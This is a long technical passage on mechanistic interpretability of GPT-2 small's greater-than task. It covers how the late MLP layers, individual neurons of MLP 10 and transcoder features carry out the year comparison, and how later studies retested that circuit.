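| MLP 8 | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | 28% | 32% |
| MLP 10 | 56% | 16% |
| MLP 11 | direct effect only | no later MLP to act through |

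MLP 8 acts mainly through later MLPs, MLP 10 acts mainly on the logits directly, and MLP 9 does both about equally. Layer order explains part of this pattern. Three MLPs follow MLP 8, two follow MLP 9 and one follows MLP 10, so indirect effects would tend to shrink towards the end of the model even if all the layers did similar work. But layer order doesn't force direct effects to grow. MLP 10's direct effect is twice that of MLP 9 and four times that of MLP 8, which reflects what those layers write to the residual stream.

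The indirect effects in the second column cover only routes through other late MLPs. MLP 8 also feeds the heads in layers 9 to 11, including head 9.1, and MLPs 9 and 10 feed the heads in later layers. The column leaves out effects through those heads, so the full indirect effects of MLPs 8 to 10 could be larger or smaller.

The percentages don't add up as shares of the computation, since the three direct drops alone total 98%, before counting MLP 11. Part of the reason is that the probability difference can go below zero, so the drops can total more than the 81.7% the model starts with. The metric also compresses differences when the model is confident. Suppose the drops are percentage points and all the probability goes to two-digit years. At 81.7%, the odds of a valid year are about 10 to 1. Patching MLP 8's direct path lowers them to about 5 to 1, and patching MLP 10's lowers them to 1.7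 to 1. On a logarithmic scale, which is closer to what the layers add to the logits, MLP 10's direct effect is 2.7 times that of MLP 8 rather than four times.

### What each layer writes

A large direct effect shows that a layer's output depends on the start year in a way that helps the model answer correctly. To see which years each layer promotes, Hanna and colleagues applied the logit lens to each layer's output for every start year and plotted the results as a grid, with start years down the side and possible answers along the top.

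A layer that promotes exactly the right answers fills the triangle to the upper right of the diagonal, because each row should begin just after its own start year. MLPs 9 and 10 show this triangle. MLP 11 promotes roughly the first 50 years after the start year, so its triangle fades out. Hanna and colleagues interpret the fading as a limit on how long the event lasted. Such a limit is sensible for a war or a marriage, but the probability difference can't measure how well MLP 11 enforces it, because the metric treats 1715 and 1795 as equally valid answers for a start year of 1710.

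MLP 8's grid has a diagonal line instead of a triangle, so its effect is concentrated on the start year. The heads also show a diagonal, because their outputs raise the logit of the start year. Hanna and colleagues take this to be a marker of the year that later components use for the comparison. On this account, MLP 8 mostly prepares input for MLPs 9 to 11, which fits its direct drop of 14% and indirect drop of 39%. The logit lens doesn't show what this input consists of, since the later MLPs may respond to parts of MLP 8's output that hardly affect the logits.

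The diagonal in the heads' outputs means that they mark the start year, which is a wrong answer because only later years are valid. A head that marks it therefore pushes the model slightly towards a mistake. Patching such a head's direct path moves the mark from, say, 32 to 01. Both are wrong answers, so the probability difference should barely change. But head 9.1 has a large direct effect, which suggests that it also writes something besides the mark.

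Hanna and colleagues conclude from the effects and the grids that the heads identify the start year and that MLPs 9, 10 and 11 carry out the comparison jointly and in steps. The evidence that they work jointly is good, since all three layers write a usable answer and each affects the logits directly. It is less certain that they work in steps. The search showed that the later MLPs depend on the earlier ones, but a later MLP could depend on an earlier one only for the start year, without refining a partial comparison.

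### Testing the whole circuit

In the main test, most of the model runs on the 01-input, and only the connections in the circuit carry the true start year. The circuit's heads send their original outputs to the late MLPs and the logits, and the late MLPs send theirs to one another and to the logits. Everything else that reaches the late MLPs or the logits comes from the 01-input, so the late MLPs receive a mix of the true start year and 01.

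With this mixture, the model still reaches a probability difference of 72.7%. Hanna and colleagues report this as 89.5% of the original, but 72.7 divided by the original 81.7 is 89.0%, and rounding can't explain the gap. The half-point discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion that these connections account for most of the model's performance on the task.

The cutoff sharpness rises from 6% in the full model to 8% in the circuit. A sharper cutoff may be better for the task, but it makes the circuit less faithful to the model, as did the name circuit's score of 114% without its negative name movers. Something outside the circuit probably makes the full model's cutoff less sharp. The extended circuit from the appendix has a probability difference of 71.5%, almost as high as the main circuit's, but its sharpness is 10.5%, or 1.75 times that of the full model.

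In the reverse test, the circuit receives the 01-input and everything outside it receives the true year. The probability difference falls to −36.6%, which means that the model gives more probability to wrong years than to valid ones, as it would if the start year were 01. A model that had only lost the start year would score close to zero on average, since about half of the possible answers would be valid. The negative score is stronger evidence for the circuit than a score of zero would be, because it shows that the rest of the model can't override the year that the circuit carries.

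In both tests, each late MLP runs whole, with all 3,072 of its neurons computing their activations from whatever input the test provides. The 72.7% would therefore be the same whether MLP 10's contribution came from ten neurons or two thousand, and whether those neurons looked up memorized answers or compared numbers in some more general way. The score supports the claim that these four layers and their connections are enough, but any account of their neurons, including the one Hanna and colleagues later give for MLP 10, needs separate tests.

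### Later tests of the same circuit

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) reports three strict statistical tests of the greater-than circuit, which passed none of them.

In their equivalence test, Shi and colleagues check whether the circuit and the full model are equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt. The greater-than circuit unsurprisingly fails, since it averages 72.7% against the full model's 81.7%. In their minimality test, they check whether the circuit contains connections it doesn't need. For comparison, they add random paths to the circuit, remove connections from those paths and record how much the score changes. Removing at least one of the greater-than circuit's own connections changed the score no more than removing these random ones.

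The independence test is harder to interpret. If the circuit performs the whole task, the score of the rest of the model, with the circuit removed, should be statistically independent of the full model's score. For the greater-than circuit, the two scores were related, and Shi and colleagues take such a result to mean that some information about the task survives outside the circuit. That may be true, but 01-inputs allow another possible explanation. If the rest of the model behaves as if the start year were 01, it will score worse on late start years, because more of the years it promotes are wrong. The full model's score probably also varies with the start year. If it does, the two scores will be related even when the rest of the model has no information about the true year.

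These failures show that the circuit is an approximation with some surplus connections, but they don't indicate a problem specific to the late MLPs. The name circuit also failed all three tests. Of the six circuits tested, only the two that researchers had built into a model by hand passed all three.

Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran a retest that is more informative about the MLPs. In *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition*, they kept only eight heads from the greater-than circuit. They left all twelve MLPs running, as Wang and colleagues had in the name task.

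| What runs normally | Probability difference | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| The full model | 0.817 | 100% |
| Eight heads and all twelve MLPs | 0.768 | 94% |
| The circuit's heads and MLPs 8 to 11 | 0.727 | 89% |

The 0.768 score includes the contribution of the MLPs, which are not in the list of eight heads. The experiments above show that the comparison happens in the MLPs, so the score overstates how much of the task the heads explain on their own. The late MLPs in the name circuit could be contributing to that circuit's score in the same way.

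The last two rows come from different methods, so the gap of 0.041 between them doesn't cleanly measure what the other eight MLPs add. Hsu and colleagues replaced the other heads' outputs with averages over 100 prompts with impossible date ranges, while the 0.727 comes from patching individual connections with 01-inputs. Hsu and colleagues warn that the two results are not directly comparable.

Researchers still use the 01-inputs to test newer methods. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) compares circuits whose connections apply at every token position with circuits whose connections can apply at only some positions. On the greater-than task, the position-aware circuits reached similar faithfulness with orders of magnitude fewer connections. This fits the first search's assumption that the late MLPs directly affect the answer only at the last position. The 2025 study also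 adds a stricter measure, which checks whether the circuit and the model predict the same next token. A circuit can match the model's probability difference but give the highest probability to a different year, because the probability difference pools all valid years.

### The circuit on other prompts

A circuit found with one sentence pattern might depend on that pattern's wording, so Hanna and colleagues tried three other prompts that the model also continues with a number greater than the last one. In each test, they ablated everything outside the original circuit and measured how much of the full model's probability difference remained.

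| Prompt | Recovery |
|---|---|
| "The siege started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" | 98.8% |
| "The price of that ring ranges from 17YY to 17", with dollar signs before the numbers | 88.9% |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17" | 67.8% |

These figures come from the latest version of the paper. An earlier version gives 98.4% and 96.4% for the first two prompts, so the exact recovery on the price prompt is uncertain, though it is high in both versions.

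The original circuit does not fully account for the model's behavior on the number sequence. When Hanna and colleagues repeated the search on this prompt, they found that MLP 8 also relies on MLP 7, which in turn relies on heads 6.1 and 7.11. Adding MLP 7 and the two heads raises recovery to 90.3% (one passage in the earlier version gives 82.8%). The late MLPs are still the main direct contributors on this prompt, but the original circuit does not include all the components that supply their input.

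The circuit also operates on prompts that call for a smaller number. "The siege ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17" should continue with a number below YY, and so should "The siege lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7", because years BC count down. In both cases GPT-2 small favours numbers above YY. Patching the individual components gives nearly the same results as on the original prompts, and the circuit recovers more than 90% of the model's behaviour. Impeding the circuit improves the model's score when the score rewards smaller numbers.

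These errors show that the late MLPs promote numbers above the one that the heads bring in, even when "ended" and "started" have changed places and the correct answer is a lower number. Either nothing in the model detects the reversal, or that information doesn't reach these layers. After a short random sequence of four-digit numbers, the model also mostly continues with a number above the last one, although no continuation is more correct than another. Hanna and colleagues found that it uses the same circuit there. The preference weakens as the sequence gets longer and disappears at about 20 numbers.

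On some other prompts the model uses different heads and MLPs. After "17YY is smaller than 17" it always predicts YY, although the greater-than circuit would have produced a correct answer. After a decreasing sequence such as "1799, 1753, 1733, 1701, 16YY, 16" it spreads its probability roughly evenly on both sides of YY. After "1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17" it often predicts a number one higher instead of two higher. The late MLPs' comparison depends on context, but the contexts that trigger it don't match those in which it is useful.

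Hanna and colleagues became more cautious about how general the mechanism is. Their 2023 NeurIPS abstract calls it "complex but general", and the latest version drops "but general". They place it somewhere between memorization and general mathematical ability. The circuit works across several kinds of sentence, but the model fails at related operations such as less-than. The late MLPs could also work as a lookup table, in which the heads supply a year and the MLPs promote the years memorized as coming after it. Hanna and colleagues found that the late MLPs' inputs arrange the years in order, but removing the dimensions that hold this arrangement had little effect on performance.

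Other models may solve the problem in different parts of the network. Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, 2026) asked six larger models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" They found that a few attention heads write the result of the comparison in the Qwen family, while in the Llama and Gemma models the relevant information appears earlier and is spread over more components.

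## Explaining a late MLP by its neurons: MLP 10

The tests of the greater-than circuit treated each late MLP as a unit, so they don't show what its individual neurons do. Hanna and colleagues closely examined the neurons of one layer, MLP 10. They chose it because it contributes directly to the answer, so much of its work should be visible in its neurons' outputs.

### Patching 3,072 neurons one at a time

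For each neuron in MLP 10, Hanna and colleagues replaced its direct contribution to the logits with its contribution on the 01-input. The other 3,071 neurons and all of layer 11 kept their original values. They then measured the change in the probability difference and found that most neurons hardly changed it.

Patching changes neuron $i$'s output from $a_i(s)\,v_i$ to $a_i(01)\,v_i$, where $a_i(s)$ is its activation when the start year ends in $s$ and $v_i$ is its fixed output vector. A neuron that fires equally strongly on both prompts therefore has a patching effect of exactly zero, even if it always raises the logits of later years. The ranking finds neurons whose activation depends on the start year and misses those whose output stays the same.

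Ranking neurons by probability difference also undervalues those that act close to the cutoff. The metric captures how much probability moves from wrong years to valid ones, and a neuron that affects only one or two years can't move much. It will rank low even if the sharp cutoff after the start year depends on it.

In the name task, removing MLPs one at a time had little effect, but removing eleven together had a large one. Later components might have compensated for a single missing MLP, or heads might have shifted their attention. Neither can happen here, because only a neuron's direct path to the logits changes. But thousands of tiny effects can add up, so a near-zero score for each of 3,000 neurons doesn't show that they are irrelevant as a group.

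### Heatmaps of the strongest neurons

Hanna and colleagues applied the logit lens to each important neuron to see what it writes. This gave a fixed pattern over the possible answers, which they scaled by the neuron's activation for each start year. They plotted the result as a heatmap with the same layout as the grids for whole layers.

None of the three strongest neurons has a heatmap that looks like greater-than. Each raises or lowers certain output years for certain start years. The appendix shows the next seven and describes three of the top ten in words:

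| Rank in MLP 10 | Start years for which it acts | Effect on output years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | all except about 10 to 50 | a distinct pattern of raised and lowered years |
| 4 | all, at a fairly constant strength | raises later years |
| 10 | roughly the last ten | lowers all years |

The neuron ranked fourth has the same effect whether the war began in 1705 or 1790. This effect helps the probability difference because later years are more often valid, but it involves no comparison with the start year. The neuron's high rank is slightly odd, since a truly constant neuron would score zero. A possible explanation is that it fires when the heads pass on a clear start-year signal, and fires less when the year is 01, which the heads attend to less.

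The neuron ranked tenth lowers every year's logit by the same amount. This shifts probability from years to other tokens but leaves the proportions among the years unchanged. For a start year like 97, where nearly every two-digit answer is wrong, this can raise the score by shrinking the penalty for wrong years, but it doesn't help the model choose between 96 and 98.

When Hanna and colleagues summed the contributions of the top ten neurons, a rough greater-than pattern appeared. The pattern was much clearer with the top 100 and the top 200, and the logit lens values consistently rose between the start year and the year after it. They judged these sums from heatmaps, which show that a small fraction of the neurons can produce the right kind of pattern but don't measure how much of MLP 10's direct effect that fraction accounts for.

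Hanna and colleagues checked these readings by path patching. They recorded the logits of all the years in the unaltered model, patched one neuron's direct path with its 01 value, and took the difference in the logits. Unlike the lens, this measure includes the final layer norm. For the top three neurons, the two methods gave essentially the same patterns.

They also patched the top ten neurons together and compared the effect with the sum of the effects of patching each one separately. The two matched, so the final layer norm doesn't stop these neurons' effects from adding, and summing their heatmaps is a fair way to combine the effects.

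### Why one neuron can't compute greater-than

Let $u_i(y)$ be the amount by which one unit of neuron $i$'s activation raises the logit of output year $y$. The neuron's whole heatmap is then

$$T_i(s,y) = a_i(s)\,u_i(y).$$

Every row of this table is the same list of numbers, $u_i$, multiplied by a number that depends on the start year, so the table has rank one.

A greater-than table has positive entries for valid years and negative entries for the rest. For the answers 10, 40 and 80, the signs should be −, +, + when the start year is 20 and −, −, + when it is 60. A single neuron produces a rank-one table, in which the row for 60 is a multiple of the row for 20. A positive multiple keeps all three signs and a negative one flips all three, so no multiple flips the sign for 40 alone. One neuron therefore can't produce the greater-than table, whatever its weights.

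Strictly, the signs don't matter to the model. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every year in a row changes nothing among the years. But the argument survives this objection. The step from one output year to the next is

$$T_i(s,y+1) - T_i(s,y) = a_i(s)\,\big[u_i(y+1) - u_i(y)\big].$$

The start year can make the neuron's largest step bigger or smaller but can't move it. If the step is between 32 and 33 for one start year, it is there for every start year at which the neuron is active. Computing greater-than requires a step whose position changes with the start year.

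### A worked example with four years

Several neurons can together produce a table that none of them could produce alone. In a toy example, which is not GPT-2's own mechanism, suppose there are only four years, 1 to 4, and the start year can be 1, 2 or 3, since no year comes after 4. The logit of every output year gets a constant +1. Neuron $k$ has an activation of 1 when the start year is at least $k$ and 0 otherwise. When active, it subtracts 2 from the logit of year $k$.

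If the start year is 2, neurons 1 and 2 fire. They subtract 2 from years 1 and 2, which leaves −1, −1, +1, +1. The full table is exact:

| Start year | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

Neuron 2's heatmap has a single dark strip in the column for year 2, starting at start year 2, and is not recognisable as greater-than on its own. The heatmaps from MLP 10 are also hard to interpret individually, and the triangle appears only in their sum.

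The example uses three neurons for three start years, and fewer would not work. The constant doesn't help, because the softmax cancels it. Each start year needs its step in a different place, and the sum of $m$ rank-one tables has rank at most $m$. By the same reasoning, exact steps for all 97 start years from 02 to 98 would take at least 97 neurons, if neurons alone supplied them. GPT-2 doesn't produce exact steps, so it can use fewer. Given this count, it is unsurprising that ten neurons give a blurred triangle and one or two hundred give a sharper one.

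### Correct signs without a comparison

A heatmap can have all the right signs and still be useless to the model. For example, the table $y - s$, the output year minus the start year, is positive for every later year and zero or negative for the others, so a two-colour plot of it would show the triangle. Yet the table is the sum of just two terms, one that writes $y$ at constant strength and one that subtracts $s$ from every year.

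The softmax removes the second term:

$$\frac{e^{\,y-s}}{\sum_{z} e^{\,z-s}} = \frac{e^{\,y}}{\sum_{z} e^{\,z}}.$$

The two terms get every sign right, but the prediction is the same for every start year, with 63% of the probability on 99. The rise in the MLP 10 heatmaps between the start year and the next is therefore better evidence than the signs, because the softmax can't cancel it.

Two neurons can do better than this if the cutoff doesn't have to be sharp. Suppose the logits follow $-c\,(y - s - 15)^2$, which peaks 15 years after the start year. Expanding the square gives terms in $y$ alone, a term in $s$ alone that the softmax cancels, and the product $2c\,s\,y$. One neuron with constant activation can supply the terms in $y$ alone. Another, whose activation is proportional to the start year, can supply the product by adding more to the logits of later years.

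With a standard deviation of 7.5 years and a start year in the middle of the century, this invented mechanism reaches a probability difference of about 95%, higher than GPT-2's 81.7%. But its cutoff sharpness is only about 0.4%, compared with GPT-2's 6.0%. Very few neurons could produce a high probability difference, but a sharp cutoff at the start year takes many.

### How many neurons matter

Later work on the same model gives a different kind of count. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, trained an on-off switch for every neuron, head and layer in GPT-2 small. A neuron that is switched on passes its activation from the original prompt, and one that is switched off passes its activation from a prompt with the start year 01. Training rewards a small circuit that still does the task and matches the full model's output. For greater-than,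 these neurons stayed on:

| Late MLP | Neurons kept, of 3,072 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | 382 | 12% |
| MLP 9 | 481 | 16% |
| MLP 10 | 619 | 20% |
| MLP 11 | 420 | 14% |

The resulting circuit gets the task right on 99.2% of test prompts. By this measure, about 1,900 of the 12,288 neurons in the late MLPs are enough to do the task together with the rest of the circuit.

The count of 619 neurons for MLP 10 is consistent with the top-ten heatmap. Hanna and colleagues patched only each neuron's direct effect on the logits, whereas Haider and colleagues also kept neurons that matter through MLP 11. The count also depends on how strongly training penalises circuit size, so it isn't the smallest number that would work. The test score used by Haider and colleagues ignores the ten years on either side of the start year, so it can't show whether the circuit keeps the sharp edge, though training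 does penalise departures from the model's own predictions.

The switches identify a set of neurons without explaining any of them, and another run might not keep the same ones. Haider and colleagues found consistent circuits across five random seeds, but they ran that check on the name task in a Llama model.

A more direct way to test a short list of neurons is to keep only those neurons and ablate the rest of the layer. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) did this for addition in Llama, one of Meta's language models. Keeping 0.2% of the neurons in layer 18 and setting the rest to zero lowered accuracy only from 95% to 86%. The top ten neurons of MLP 10 are a slightly larger share of their layer, 0.3%, but their summed heatmap is imperfect and doesn't provide a comparable accuracy score. Dunefsky and colleagues later ran the keep-only test on MLP 10 to compare its neurons with learned features.

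Removing neurons from every layer at once is much less informative, because it can't show whether the neurons that matter are in the late layers. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) set 30% of GPT-2's MLP neurons to zero, choosing them by the size of their input weights. Accuracy on the name task fell from 94.8% to 17.7%, although all 26 heads of the circuit were still in place. Head 9.6 put 65% of its attention on the repeated name and 5% on the correct name. So MLP neurons help to direct the name movers, as the joint ablation of MLPs 1 to 11 had suggested.

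Removing the neurons also damaged the model more generally, raising its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) on a set of simple stories from 11.5 to 74.6. It isn't entirely clear which neurons were removed, because the paper's description of the method says those with the smallest weights, while its discussion of the result refers to the largest. For greater-than, Faumi and Sumanathilaka conclude that whether heads or neurons matter more depends on the circuit. This fits the task, whose comparison happens in the MLPs, but it doesn't explain what any neuron in MLP 10 does.

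### The order of the years in the input

The heatmaps describe what the neurons write. Explaining why they fire requires looking at what they receive.

Hanna and colleagues took 97 prompts, one for each start year, and recorded the residual stream entering each late MLP at the last position. They applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and plotted the inputs along the top two. The start years increase clockwise around the plot. The outputs of head 7.10, which is in the circuit, show the same order, but those of head 7.8, which is outside it, do not.

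The model's fixed vectors for the two-digit tokens are already arranged by size, except that 02 to 09 form a separate cluster. The heads would only have to bring the two groups together and carry the result to the last position.

A neuron fires when its input lies far enough in the direction of its input weights. If the years lay in order along a straight line, a single neuron could fire for every start year above some value, as in the four-year example. If they lay along a curve, a single neuron could also fire for years at both ends but not for those in the middle. The third-ranked neuron has this pattern and doesn't fire for start years of about 10 to 50.

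However, the causal tests give this idea little support. When Hanna and colleagues ablated the directions found by PCA, performance barely changed. They also tried LEACE, a method that makes the smallest change to a set of vectors that prevents any linear predictor from recovering a chosen property from them. Removing the start year from the heads' outputs with LEACE lowered the probability difference from 81.7% to 64.7%.

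The 64.7% has several possible explanations. The late MLPs may use the start year in a nonlinear form, which LEACE doesn't remove, or they may get it from components whose outputs weren't edited. The result also depends on how the researcher codes the year. If the year is a single number, LEACE removes one direction, but if each of the 97 years is a separate category, it can remove up to 96.

A fourth possibility is that the model lost most of its information about the start year and still scored well. A model that spread its probability evenly over 90 to 99 on every prompt would have an average probability difference of 91% across the start years 02 to 98. Some bias toward later years is plausible, because MLP 10 has at least one strong neuron that raises them regardless of the start year. Cutoff sharpness after erasure would test this possibility better than the probability difference.

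Removing two directions did not disrupt performance, but this is also weaker evidence than it may seem. PCA finds the directions with the most variation, which may not be the ones the neurons respond to. And if several directions carry the same information, removing one of them has little effect.

Adding a direction tests something different from removing it. In the Qwen models that compare two numbers and answer "Yes" or "No", Bhardia and colleagues added the main PCA direction of a head's output at various strengths. The model's preference between the two answers shifted roughly in proportion to the strength and often reversed. That direction separates true comparisons from false ones, so it encodes the answer, whereas the directions in GPT-2 encode the number to compare. The closest test in GPT-2 would be to move the input for 1732 along the curve towards 1760 and check whether the cutoff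 also moves.

### Why each neuron fires

The account of MLP 10 explains its neurons' outputs fairly well but explains little about what makes them fire. It doesn't explain why the third-ranked neuron stops firing at about 10 and starts again at about 50, or why the tenth-ranked neuron responds only to the last years of the century.

The calculation that would address this is straightforward to set up. A neuron's activation depends on $w_i \cdot \hat{x} + b_i$. With the layer norm's scale held fixed, this number splits into one part for each earlier component:

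$$w_i \cdot \hat{x} + b_i = \text{(part from head 9.1)} + \text{(part from MLP 8)} + \text{(part from MLP 9)} + \dots + b_i.$$

Plotting each part against the start year would show which component switches the neuron on. If MLP 9 supplied most of the variation, one could split its part into the contributions of its 3,072 neurons. The layer-level patching showed that MLP 10 relies mostly on MLPs 8 and 9, but not what information they provide. They might provide a clearer version of the start year, a partial comparison, or both.

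Researchers have made more progress in other models on identifying what neurons respond to. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J adds two numbers $a$ and $b$. They describe its representation of a number as a helix, which combines the number's size with several periodic functions of it. They fitted the inputs of individual neurons using the helices for $a$, $b$ and $a+b$. They found that MLPs 14 to 18 respond mainly to the two separate numbers and build the helix for the sum, while MLPs 19 to 27 respond mainly to the sum and write the answer. A similar fit for GPT-2 small could show whether MLP 10's neurons respond to the start year itself or to something the earlier late MLPs have computed from it.

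Bhardia and colleagues linked heads to particular neurons by patching the path from every head to those neurons. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, head 24.5 contributes most to a layer 30 neuron that promotes "Yes", and head 24.7 contributes most to a layer 31 neuron that promotes "No". This is much easier with two possible answers than with a hundred, because a neuron can promote one answer over the other without a moving cutoff.

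It would also help to know what the MLP 10 neurons do on ordinary text. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that their study concentrates on the model's internals and would benefit from methods based on data. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses such a method on a larger model, for a grammatical task in which the verb has to agree with a noun several words back. It examines the texts that most activate each neuron in the circuit. One neuron responds to singular nouns and third-person pronouns, and another fires before forms of "be" in several languages. If the strongest neurons in MLP 10 fired before large numbers of every kind, including prices and page numbers, that would suggest something broader than a set of facts about years.

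The other late MLPs have been explained in even less detail. Hanna and colleagues say they observed the same division of work among neurons there, but their neuron heatmaps are for MLP 10. Similar heatmaps for MLP 8 would explain little, since that layer acts mainly through later MLPs and the logit lens doesn't show those effects. *Darkness Visible* (2026) studies MLP 11's neurons, but on general text rather than this task. It interprets 27 of them as a routing mechanism that controls whether the layer intervenes in a prediction, and describes the roughly 3,040 neurons that this mechanism controls as opaque.

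### Lookup table or number comparison

The late MLPs may work as a lookup table that stores the valid answers for each start year, or they may use the size of the number.

A single MLP layer has enough neurons to memorise GPT-2's task. In a second invented solution to the four-year table, neuron $k$ fires only when the start year is exactly $k$ and adds 2 to every later year, with a constant of −1 instead of +1. This gives the same summed table as before. Doing the same for GPT-2's task would take 97 of the layer's 3,072 neurons, one per start year. A clean triangle in the summed heatmap is therefore equally compatible with thresholds on an ordered scale and with a separate entry for each year.

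If MLP 10 uses a lookup table, each neuron should respond to one start year or a few unrelated ones, whereas if it compares years, each should respond to a continuous range. The strong neurons that Hanna and colleagues describe respond to wide ranges, which somewhat favours comparison. But a model could also memorise facts about ranges, such as that a start year in the 1790s leaves few later years in the century. Evidence from other units is also mixed. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, found some learned features in GPT-2 small that act for only one or a few start years.

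The ordered inputs are the main evidence for number representations. Hanna and colleagues point to earlier research on a toy transformer trained on modular addition, whose number representations became orderly only when it stopped overfitting and began to generalise. The same circuit also works for prices and number sequences, which stored facts about wars wouldn't explain. However, ablating the ordered directions had little effect, and the model can't do less-than or recognise when a number should stay the same. If the late MLPs represented size in a general way, the model should be able to do both.

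Failure on less-than is only moderate evidence of memorisation, though, because the late MLPs might compare numbers properly but have no way to reverse the output when the sentence requires it. Hanna and colleagues accordingly write in their conference poster that the circuit "may have memorized the greater-than response".

Even if the model looks up later years in a stored list, it does more than recall whole sentences. It must first recognise that the context calls for a later number, find the right number to start from and move it to the last position. Steering the input between two start years would test more directly whether the model uses such a list. Threshold neurons should switch on one after another as the input moves from 32 to 60, while neurons that each store a single year should respond only when the input is close to that year.

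## Explaining a late MLP by learned features

The neurons of MLP 10 are hard to interpret one at a time, and what makes them fire is mostly unknown. Neurons in other models are also hard to interpret, because a single neuron often activates on several unrelated concepts, which researchers call polysemanticity. Some researchers therefore train a second network to re-express what a layer does, and they interpret that network's hidden units, or features, instead of the layer's neurons.

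A sparse autoencoder expresses one vector, such as the output of MLP 10, as a sum of a few active features, but it doesn't describe how the MLP computed that output from its input. Suppose a feature before an MLP represents Polish surnames, and patching shows that it activates some feature after the MLP. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that this result holds only for the prompt tested. On another prompt, the surname feature might have no effect, or English surnames might have the same effect. The link runs through thousands of neurons whose responses depend on the rest of the input.

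A transcoder avoids this problem by imitating the whole MLP from input to output.

### The equations and the training loss

If $\hat{x}$ is again the normalised input to the MLP, a transcoder computes

$$\text{TC}(x) = \sum_{j} z_j\, d_j + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad z_j = \text{ReLU}(e_j \cdot \hat{x} + b_j).$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The encoder vector $e_j$ determines when feature $j$ activates, $z_j$ is its activation, and the decoder vector $d_j$ is what the feature writes. $b_j$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are constants. This is almost the formula for the MLP, with ReLU in place of GELU and many more units. The GPT-2 small transcoders that Dunefsky and colleagues trained have 24,576 features per layer, compared with the MLP's 3,072 neurons.

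Training minimises

$$\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

over 60 million tokens of web text. The first term penalises differences between the two outputs. The second penalises activation, which pushes most features to zero on any given token, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Neither term refers to the MLP's neurons. A transcoder that gives the right output by a different route therefore has the same loss as one that follows the neurons, if its features are equally sparse.

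### How one feature activates another

Whether feature $j$ in layer 10 fires depends on $e_j \cdot \hat{x} + b_j$. Like a neuron's input, this number splits into one part per earlier component. If a transcoder stands in for an earlier MLP, the MLP's part splits again, into one term for each feature $i$:

$$z_i \,(d_i \cdot e_j).$$

The activation $z_i$ depends on the prompt, while the product $d_i \cdot e_j$ comes from the weights alone. If the product is 0.5, an activation of 4 adds 2 to the input of feature $j$, and an inactive feature adds nothing. The product describes the direct connection on every prompt, up to the layer norm's scale, but it doesn't determine whether feature $j$ fires. If $b_j$ is −3, feature $j$ needs more than 1 from other sources, in addition to that 2, to fire.

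Neurons have the same property. An earlier neuron contributes $a_i\,(v_i \cdot w_j)$ to a later one, and $v_i \cdot w_j$ is fixed. The split gives transcoders an advantage over sparse autoencoders but not over neurons. A transcoder improves on neurons only if fewer of its units are active at a time or if those units are easier to interpret.

A link can also run through an attention head, in which case the term is the head's attention weight times $e_j \cdot (W_{OV}\, d_i)$, where $W_{OV}$ is the fixed matrix that determines what the head copies. The method takes the attention weight as given, so it can show what head 9.1 passes to MLP 10 but not why the head attends to the start year.

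For features in layer 0, a researcher can also multiply the encoder vector by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The resulting de-embedding scores show which tokens activate the feature most strongly.

Dunefsky and colleagues tested how well these links explain a late MLP on ordinary text. They picked nine random features from the MLP 8 transcoder and used the links to guess what each responded to, without reading any text that activated it. One feature received input from layer 0 features for semicolons, opening brackets, surnames and years. They guessed that it fired on semicolons in academic citations, and it did. They rated five of the nine guesses as successes, two as mostly successful and two as failures. One success was correctly guessing that a feature was largely uninterpretable. This work made more progress on why units fire than the neuron studies did for MLP 10, although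 it studied the transcoder's features rather than the MLP's own units.

### The features that respond to the start year

For the year task, Dunefsky and colleagues first traced the most important paths backwards on a single prompt. The paths ran through features of MLP 10, which earlier features activated via head 9.1. They then ran 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17" and ranked MLP 10's features by how much their activations varied with the start year.

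The top features had strong links, through head 9.1, to layer 0 features for two-digit numbers, both on particular prompts and in the fixed products, which don't depend on any prompt. The links in the fixed products somewhat surprised Dunefsky and colleagues, since only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers.

For each of the three most variable features, Dunefsky and colleagues plotted two curves over the hundred years. One shows the logit lens reading for each output year, and the other shows a de-embedding score for each start year, summed over the ten layer 0 features with the strongest links through head 9.1. Each feature raises the years after its highest-scoring start years and lowers the years before them. They suggest that MLP 10 may work approximately through a small set of features that each fire for a range of start years and promote the years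 after it.

This account is simpler than the one from the neuron heatmaps, and it covers both input and output. The input side is incomplete, though, because MLP 10 relies mostly on MLPs 8 and 9 for this task, while the de-embedding scores follow only the direct route from head 9.1 to MLP 10. The scores show that this route favours sensible start years, but they don't measure how much of a feature's activation it supplies.

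### Top features against top neurons

Dunefsky and colleagues next compared features with neurons directly. They took the 100 features and the 100 neurons of MLP 10 whose activations varied most over the prompts. For each $k$ from 1 to 100, they kept the top $k$ features or the top $k$ neurons, set all the others in the layer to zero and measured the average probability difference.

With fewer than 24 units, the features did better than the neurons. A handful of features recovered most of the original model's performance, while reaching the same level took many more neurons. The paper plots the scores but doesn't give numbers. At about 24 features, the transcoder's score drops sharply and it no longer outperforms the neurons. Even with every feature active, the transcoder doesn't match the original model.

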